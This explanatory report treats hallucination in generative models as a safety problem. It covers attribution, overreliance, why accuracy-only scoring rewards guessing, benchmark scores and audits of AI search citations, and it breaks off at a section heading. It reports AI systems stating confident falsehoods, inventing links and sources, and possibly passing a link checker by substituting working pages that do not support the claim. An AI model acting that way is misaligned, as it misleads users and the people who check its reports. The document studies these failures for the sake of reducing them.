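# Hallucination in generative models as a safety problem: wrong attribution, overreliance, and the limits of watermarks and provenance records

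## What hallucination, attribution and overreliance mean, and how they combine into harm

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video after learning statistical patterns from large collections of material. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer by predicting one small piece of text after another. Text that fits the learned patterns is often correct, but when it is wrong, it usually reads just as smoothly. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material the model had to work from.

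OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a simple case of hallucination. The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. If the chatbot had answered "I don't know", OpenAI would have counted that as an abstention, separate from both correct answers and errors.

Attribution means linking a statement to its source, or a piece of content to its maker. Overreliance means a reader accepts or acts on output that is wrong.

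### Two kinds of hallucination

The oldest way to classify hallucinations comes from systems that summarised documents or described tables, where the output could be checked against its source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article stated that the regulator approved it in 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as the claim that "the Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, was hunted to extinction in 1885.

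Extrinsic output can still be true, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The source neither supports nor contradicts the added information, and the problem is that nobody can verify it from the source. A true answer can also contradict its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A grader would mark this answer wrong if judging it against the passage, but right if judging it against the real world.

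The disagreement extends to ordinary errors such as outdated facts. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is not hallucinating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, lists outdated information about events as an example of hallucination. Anyone who compares scores across tests is therefore partly comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explicitly warns.

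In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "hallucination" should refer only to confident errors, because "I'm not sure, but maybe 1967" gives the reader a reason to check that a flat "1967" does not. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

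Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors into two kinds by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, and checking whether the right answer ever appears. If it does, the model had usable knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If the model never gives the right answer and never admits doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The labels depend on how many rephrasings the tester tries, since one more attempt can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse. They settle after about ten. The distinction is useful because existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

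### Truth, support and origin

A reader of an AI answer can ask whether it is true, whether the cited source supports it, and who or what produced it. These are separate questions, but readers can easily mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) precisely defines when a source supports a statement. A statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a passage *P* that the system offers as its source if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense on its own. For example, "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the checker fills in, from the conversation so far, who "he" is and when he was 25.

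The paper's running example is George Harrison of the Beatles. The passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, to November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. How much a reader may have to infer is a matter of judgment. In a harder case from the same paper, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

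Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of it. They take the source as given and assign its quality to a separate check. A supported claim is thus one that the cited source does state, or plainly implies, and it may still be false. With a few invented variations, the Harrison example pulls all three questions apart:

| Answer to "How old was he?" | True? | Supported by the cited page? | Producer established? |
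|---|---|---|---|
| "25", citing the passage with both dates, in text of unknown authorship | Yes | Yes | No |
| "25", citing a page that only lists the album's tracks, in text of unknown authorship | Yes | No | No |
| "27", citing a page with the right album date and a misprinted birth year of 1941, in text of unknown authorship | No | Yes | No |
| "30", citing the track list, in text with a detectable mark from a known chatbot | No | No | Yes |

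The word "attribution" covers two of these columns. Source attribution links a claim to the document or person said to support it. Origin attribution identifies which person, device or model produced a piece of content.

Three tools serve origin attribution:

- A watermark is a signal that a generator puts into content while producing it, and that a detector can later find. Detectors make mistakes, and their false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that they wrongly report as marked.
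- A provenance record is signed information, attached to a file, about how someone made and edited it. The main industry standard is Content Credentials, also known as C2PA after its author, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.
- A label is a notice, visible to the reader, that AI made or altered the content. It may rest on a watermark, on a provenance record, or simply on the publisher's word.

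Bengio and colleagues regard watermarks and secure metadata as promising ways to verify where content came from, though skilled actors can defeat them. Even a flawless watermark on the last answer in the table would only identify the chatbot as its source, and Harrison's age would still be wrong.

### Overreliance and its opposite

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a wrong output or handing over a task that one should have kept. This definition concerns behaviour, so a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole has overrelied, however they felt about the tool. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do deadlines and heavy workloads. A clerk who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its wrong answer just before the office closes, and someone who trusts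 it may happen to check the answer and catch the error. Surveys of how much people trust AI are therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of correct output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, as a result of which the patient could die. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires the ability to tell the two apart. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on average even without this ability, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classes such behaviour as mere compliance.

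Reliance is hard to measure because a person whose final answer matches the machine's may have followed it or may have thought so all along. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people switch. For numerical questions, they can compute the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the machine's figure as a fraction of the gap between that figure and their first guess. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of one half. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such measures carry over to long conversations with a chatbot, where there may be no single moment of decision and an answer may be partly right.

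*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* defines overreliance by comparison with what the person would have achieved alone, so following a wrong answer counts only if the person would have done better without it. The more common definition counts every wrong answer a user accepts, including those the user had no realistic means of catching. It is easier to apply in an experiment, and it suits the study of harm because a bad prescription does the same damage whether or not the user could have caught the error. But it is little help in judging whether the user was careless.

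*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) connects hallucination to overreliance by treating a hallucinated response as incorrect advice and examining whether people follow it. This treatment is slightly imprecise because an unsupported answer can be true. In that case, a person who follows it has taken a risk but has not accepted an error.

### From error to harm

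A model's error causes harm only when a reader fails to notice it, someone acts on it, and the action hurts somebody. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, mentions a case in which all of this happened. A reporter who covered AI published quotations that an AI tool had made up and lost the job over it, so expertise in the subject evidently did not prevent the mistake.

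This is why hallucination belongs among safety problems as well as among problems of product quality. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences are. For hallucination, the expected harm is roughly a product:

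harm = number of answers × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that people follow × average cost of following one

The third factor combines two links of the chain. If readers miss 75% of errors and act on 80% of those they miss, they act on 60% of all errors.

Invented figures show why the product of usage, error rate and reliance matters more than any one factor. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them are wrong, and people follow 60% of the wrong ones. That makes 50 errors and 30 harmful acts. A better model gets only 4% wrong, but its users have become less careful and follow 80% of the errors. That makes 40 errors and 32 harmful acts. If they followed 75%, there would be 30 harmful acts, the same as before, because a rise of a quarter in the share of errors followed cancels out a cut of a fifth in errors. Extra use can also increase harm. If people still followed 60%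 of the errors but asked the better model 1,500 questions, there would be 36 harmful acts.

These calculations assume that every harmful act does the same amount of harm, which is never true. They also leave out the good answers. The first model gave 950 of them, and a user suspicious enough to reject one in ten would lose 95. Whether catching more errors justifies that loss depends on the stakes of each answer, which are higher in a pharmacy than in a trivia quiz.

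The arithmetic in the invented example cannot show whether people in fact check less as models improve. Axios raises the possibility that users will stop checking once AI is right often enough. It also cites research from March 2026 on service workers, which traced their failure to check AI output mainly to nobody paying attention to the errors. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely since January 2025, and that over the same period evidence has accumulated of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. That evidence does not show that the bias has grown, so the second half of the example remains a possibility that nobody has yet shown to happen widely. This is partly because researchers have worked mostly on the error rate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes the field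 because it has described what hallucination is and how often it occurs with increasing precision, but has largely not measured how users interpret it.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or changing files, may act on an error before anyone reads it. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason why an agent's failures can do more harm than a chatbot's. The share of errors followed, a factor in the product, moves towards 100% for steps that no person reviews.

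### How official frameworks classify the risks

NIST lists twelve risks of generative AI, and the chain involves three of them. NIST calls the error itself "confabulation", which covers hallucination in general and is therefore broader than the term in Kim and colleagues. Over-reliance appears under "human-AI configuration", together with needless aversion to AI. Both kinds of attribution belong under "information integrity", since NIST's description of high-integrity information includes a link to the original source and a clear chain of custody. NIST connects the entries, noting that automation bias can make the risks of confabulation worse. In a footnote, it suggests grouping confabulation under technical risks and the other two under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". "Misuse" is an odd label for overreliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as typically unintentional, although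 older automation research does use the word to mean overreliance.

The *International AI Safety Report* divides these topics differently. Bengio and colleagues put hallucination under malfunctions, as a reliability problem. They put automation bias under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy, and discuss watermarks and warning labels mainly under malicious use, as defences against fraud and fake imagery. They caution that their categories overlap. Still, a developer who worked through either framework one heading at a time could record the better model in the example above as an improvement, because the error rate fell, and never count the two extra harmful acts.

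The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body of 40 experts according to the United Nations, makes similar distinctions. It issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and the list of its domains in UN News (2026) groups information with human rights and democracy, autonomy with culture and child safety, and reliability with management and governance.

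## Why models guess: a 2026 proof and current hallucination scores

Hallucination begins with how developers train language models, and it persists partly because of how they score them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April, examines both causes. It builds on a preprint released in September 2025 by OpenAI, where most of the authors worked.

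The paper opens with a test from November 2025, in which the researchers asked three chatbots what the obscure abbreviation "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong and none abstained. The first half of the paper explains why pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, should lead to this kind of guessing even if the text contained no errors. The second half covers why later training, which is meant to stop the guessing, has not done so.

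### Writing a valid text and recognising one

The proof compares writing a valid text with deciding whether a finished text is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the "is-it-valid" problem. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this problem because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text valid if that probability is above a cut-off, and an error otherwise. A model that classifies texts poorly must also generate them poorly. This link is useful because theorists have long understood when classification fails, for instance when the data contain no pattern to learn.

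To make the comparison exact, the researchers imagine a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. The training text contains only valid ones. The judge then sits a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. Theorem 1 states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's own output is an error.
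- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors in the set. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures calibration at the judge's cut-off, which is 1/|E|. Take every text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Add up the probabilities that the model gives these texts, then the probabilities that they have in the training text. The gap between the two totals is δ.

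The judge passes an error when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writer's error rate as to the judge's.

The judge can also err by rejecting valid texts to which the model gave too little probability. Twice the loss from these rejections equals the total probability, in the training text, of texts below the cut-off. The model's total for those texts is within δ of this. Valid texts can account for little of the model's total, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| together, so the rest must be probability the model gives to errors.

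A single birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose the model has never seen the date, though the training distribution always gives it correctly. The model can do no better than assign each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date's probability is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

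The bound is useful only when δ is small. If the model instead puts all its probability on one wrong date, it is wrong every time, but δ is 1 and the bound guarantees only an error rate of at least zero.

Kalai and colleagues have good reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and pretraining continues until no such improvement remains. A small δ is a modest achievement, though, since a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. Later training can also push a model well away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues think it should, because a model that has stopped hallucinating would be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem therefore concerns pretrained models, while the chatbots people use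 have had much more training.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be asked about a fact it hasn't seen from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

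The errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The facts that appeared once, which the model may well have memorised, are used to estimate how many such people there are. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has noted 1,000 birds, 200 of them the only one of their species so far, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

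In full, the result (Theorem 3) holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The fraction with √N allows for chance in which facts appeared in the training examples, and it can put the guaranteed minimum error rate well below the singleton rate. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, that minimum is only 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. The researchers also describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. With a hundred million examples, it would get at most 20.1% wrong, so the 20%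 rule of thumb is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the lower bound by treating an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. This is valid because training reveals nothing about that date. No matter how the judge has labelled the dates by then, its expected error rate for that person is one half. The bound doubles this rate to one, so the whole probability of unseen facts counts toward the writer's error rate.

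Models would still make these errors if their training text were full of honest admissions of ignorance, which the theorem already allows for. A calibrated model learns how often people answer a certain kind of question with "I don't know" and says it equally often, but the facts it lacks are different from the ones those people lacked. When asked for a birthday it has never seen, it will still name a date as often as the training text does.

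The rule fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

The singleton rate does not explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations and include the invented case law that lawyers have filed in court. A typical paper is listed on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' references, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

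The paper gives a separate bound for errors of this kind, which applies when no setting of a model's parameters would make it good at telling correct text from incorrect text. Its example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. Suppose the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The last two words are identical in both sentences, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The paper offers no comparable calculation for references, and the explanation remains a plausible suggestion.

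### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The titles of two 2024 papers suggest that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala, who wrote the 2026 proof with two others, published *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli made a more sweeping argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat truth as a function that gives the right output for every input, and they count any departure from it as a hallucination. Given a list of models that a computer could enumerate, they construct a truth that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

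OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood. Theorem 1 allows for such a model, because its output would be so unlike the training text that δ would be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. *Hallucination is Inevitable* defines any output that differs from the right one as a failure, which includes "I don't know". That answer would not count as a failure under the narrower definition that Kim and colleagues prefer, confident error.

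Both sides can therefore be right about their mathematics, but OpenAI's reply is more relevant to safety because a made-up drug dose can do far more harm than a refusal to answer. Even so, OpenAI itself holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. To be useful, a model must also abstain on the questions it would get wrong while still answering the others. Developers still have to measure how many good answers a model would lose for each bad one it withheld.

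### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, guessing an unknown birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

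They examined ten influential tests and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading model to give replies to real chats a score out of ten. Under its instructions, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

Such scoring can hide large differences in how often models are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, was right 16.0% of the time but wrong only 20.8% of the time, because it declined to answer most of the questions. Declining also lowered its accuracy, which rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, when the researchers added an instruction to guess if unsure.

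The old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to take points off for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−L) = q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). That fraction is the threshold t. For a model that is 60% sure, the choice changes with the penalty:

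| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, the model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and a guaranteed 0.75 if it abstains, so abstaining is the better choice.

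No single L is right for every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when errors would do serious harm.

### What happened when the researchers stated the scoring

To test the idea, they took a simple remedy for hallucination and checked which kinds of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt it. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and abstains if they aren't. This would probably have caught the chatbot that produced three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, but it cannot catch a model that repeats the same mistake.

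The researchers tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models were near the frontier at the time, but newer versions have since replaced them. Each cell below shows the average score without the remedy, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
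| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, shown in the first column, the remedy appears to make Grok 4 worse, lowering its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.36. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 47% to 15%. The remedy therefore reduced right answers by 13 percentage points and wrong answers by 32, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the drop in wrong answers.

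With the rule stated and no penalty, the remedy raised Grok 4's score from 0.49 to 0.51. Under that rule, the model was always supposed to make its best guess, so abstaining made no sense, and the researchers replaced the original remedy with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The 0.36 and the 0.51 therefore come from different procedures, which makes them harder to compare.

In the columns with a penalty of 1, which all use the same procedure, the remedy helped every model whether or not the question stated the rule. A penalty alone was evidently enough to make the remedy worthwhile. Stating the rule also made the models behave better without the remedy. Grok 4, for example, went from 0.02 to 0.22.

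At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the remedy scored below zero, even though every question included the penalty for an error. Each would have scored higher if it had refused every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with an unstated rule are closer to real life, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Someone asking about a lift's weight limit, for example, is unlikely to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Tests with a stated rule measure whether a model can hold back on request. Safe use requires that ability, but it also requires the model to infer the stakes from the question, which is harder and which the experiment did not test.

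### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

At least one widely used test now penalises guessing in its main score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Models answer without search or other tools, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

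The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1. The site also publishes a "hallucination rate", and its definition is easy to mistake. Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the replies that were not correct, which means wrong and partial answers plus abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, one has to multiply:

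wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 48.3% and a hallucination rate of 4.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 68.4% and 70.0%. Multiplying the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly by its hallucination rate gives the share it answered falsely, which was 2.2% for Gemini (0.517 × 0.043) and 22.1% for Claude (0.316 × 0.700). Subtracting that share from accuracy gives the headline measure, a net score of 46.1 for Gemini and 46.3 for Claude. Despite these similar scores, Claude gave false answers about ten times as often as Gemini, and its accuracy was 20 percentage points higher.

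Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the board, got more questions right than Fable 5.1 and roughly halved the wrong answers. Artificial Analysis lists its accuracy at the highest effort setting as 79% and its net score as 67, which means it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. The listing describes a system that can use more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its full set of tests on the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's "fallback" mechanism passed messages flagged by its safety filters to another Claude model in about 8% of tasks. The Fable 5.2 entry carries the same "fallback" label.

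Which of the three models is best depends on how serious an error is. The next table shows the same answers scored with other penalties for errors. The figures for Fable 5.2 are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score (L = 1) | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.3% | 2.2% | 46.1 | 41.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 46.3 | 2.0 | −130.7 |
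| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, Fable 5.2 is clearly the best choice. At a penalty of 3 it is about level with Gemini 4 Argon, and at 9 Gemini is far ahead. A model that knew about the higher penalty in advance might abstain more, so the last two columns may understate the best score each model could get. The questions are deliberately hard, and all three models would make fewer errors on everyday ones.

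With a penalty of 1, extra answers that are right half the time leave the score unchanged, though in a hospital they would be a clear decline. This happened between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older version of the test, accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. By the formula, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed at 43.4.

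The hallucination rate is also a poor measure on its own because it can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 20 wrong out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then correctly answers ten of the questions it used to decline and makes no new errors, its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. A model can also achieve a low rate, however few questions it gets right, by declining nearly all the others. The third-lowest rate on the board, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

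This affects the company's overall ranking as well. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Including the rate partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a main ranking that penalizes guessing. But if Fable 5.1 learned to answer one more question in every hundred correctly, and had previously declined that question, the test's contribution to its index score would fall slightly, from 8.34 points to 8.33. The share of all questions answered wrongly would not have this defect, and it is also the number needed to estimate harm.

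### Memory, documents and search

A model's rank on a leaderboard like this one is a poor predictor of how it will handle a document. One model may remember an obscure person's birthday when another does not, but that difference disappears when both are given the obituary. Their summaries are then judged on whether they contradict the obituary or add something to it. A good memory may even be a disadvantage, because the model can add facts that the document does not contain. Abstention also matters less, since the answer is usually in the document. A cautious model with modest knowledge may score well from memory by often declining to answer, but it gets little credit for that on a test of summaries.

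Tests with documents also differ in the errors they can detect. Three that Artificial Analysis runs make this plain:

- In a test on long medical records, a panel of three models checks that an answer is complete and that no claim contradicts the record. An invented detail on which the record is silent could pass.
- In GDP.pdf, which covers 4,592 pages of professional documents, the grading model sees the answer and one criterion at a time but never the document, so it can catch an invention only if a criterion happens to touch on it.
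- In a set of 120 legal tasks, the graders compare each piece of work with its source documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero.

A model that tends to add plausible extra details could rank well on the first two and badly on the third. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination matters here because a test that looks only for contradictions measures only intrinsic hallucination.

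Web search changes the ranking again. A fact that appeared once, in a single newspaper obituary, is hard to retain from training but easy to look up, so search removes much of the disadvantage that Theorem 3 describes. The score then depends on whether the model searches, finds the right page and reads it correctly. In the PGGB example, the chatbots either did not use the search tool they had or had no means of searching. A model that does search can still report something that the page does not state and link to that page as the source.

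## AI search and news answers whose cited sources do not support them

Search assistants such as Perplexity, ChatGPT with web search and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of Google's results) attach links to their answers so that readers can check them. Several audits since 2025 have found that most of these links led to a real page on the right subject, but the page often did not state what the answer claimed. Failure rates differ greatly between audits, partly because some auditors counted whole answers and others counted single claims.

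### How an answer gets its links

A search assistant turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns pages, and the assistant passes text from some of them to a language model, usually with each page's title and address. The model writes an answer from this text, and links appear beside individual sentences or in a list at the end. A careful design would allow only links to pages that the assistant had opened. If the model instead writes the address piece by piece, like the rest of the answer, it can produce a plausible address for a page that doesn't exist.

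Outsiders see only the links that an AI search assistant displays. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands come to appear in AI search, cites evidence that the pages an assistant visits differ from the pages it cites. If a claim is missing from the cited page, the assistant may have taken it from another page it read, drawn it from the model's training, or made it up.

Attribution can fail at several points. The examples below come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters.

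| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The page does not exist | ChatGPT linked to articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP on why people hate Tesla. RTP's online team confirmed that there were no such articles. |
| The page is irrelevant | Asked about the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from Belgium's VRT, including a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. |
| The page is relevant but does not state the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that appeared in neither of its two sources. |
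| The answer credits the wrong publisher | Gemini credited the German broadcaster DW with reports on when particular tariffs began, but linked to the American network CBS. |

Software can test whether a page opens, but someone has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim. Even then, the reader may not notice that the answer cites the wrong publisher, because the CBS page could well confirm the dates.

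An answer can match its cited source and still be wrong if the source is out of date. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article from Canada's CBC when it stated that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join, but Sweden had joined in 2024.

### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links automatically. When a link didn't open, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they concluded that the page had existed but gone offline; otherwise, they counted the link as invented. Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented.

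Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with links throughout, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search assistants. The 10.7% is an average over two agents. Google's, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may link only to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect it to confirm this.

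The paper describes its figures as conservative lower bounds, partly because they exclude pages that block automated visitors. However, the figures also count a real page as invented if it vanished before the archive copied it, which pushes them up. The paper reports 53,090 links for this experiment, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, and the difference is unexplained. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

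Dead links look fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their own answers. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify about a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often because a site blocked it or required payment, but when the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, most worked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

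However, the tool does not check the page's content, so a model can pass the test by replacing an invented address with the address of a working page that does not support the claim.

### What journalists found in answers about the news

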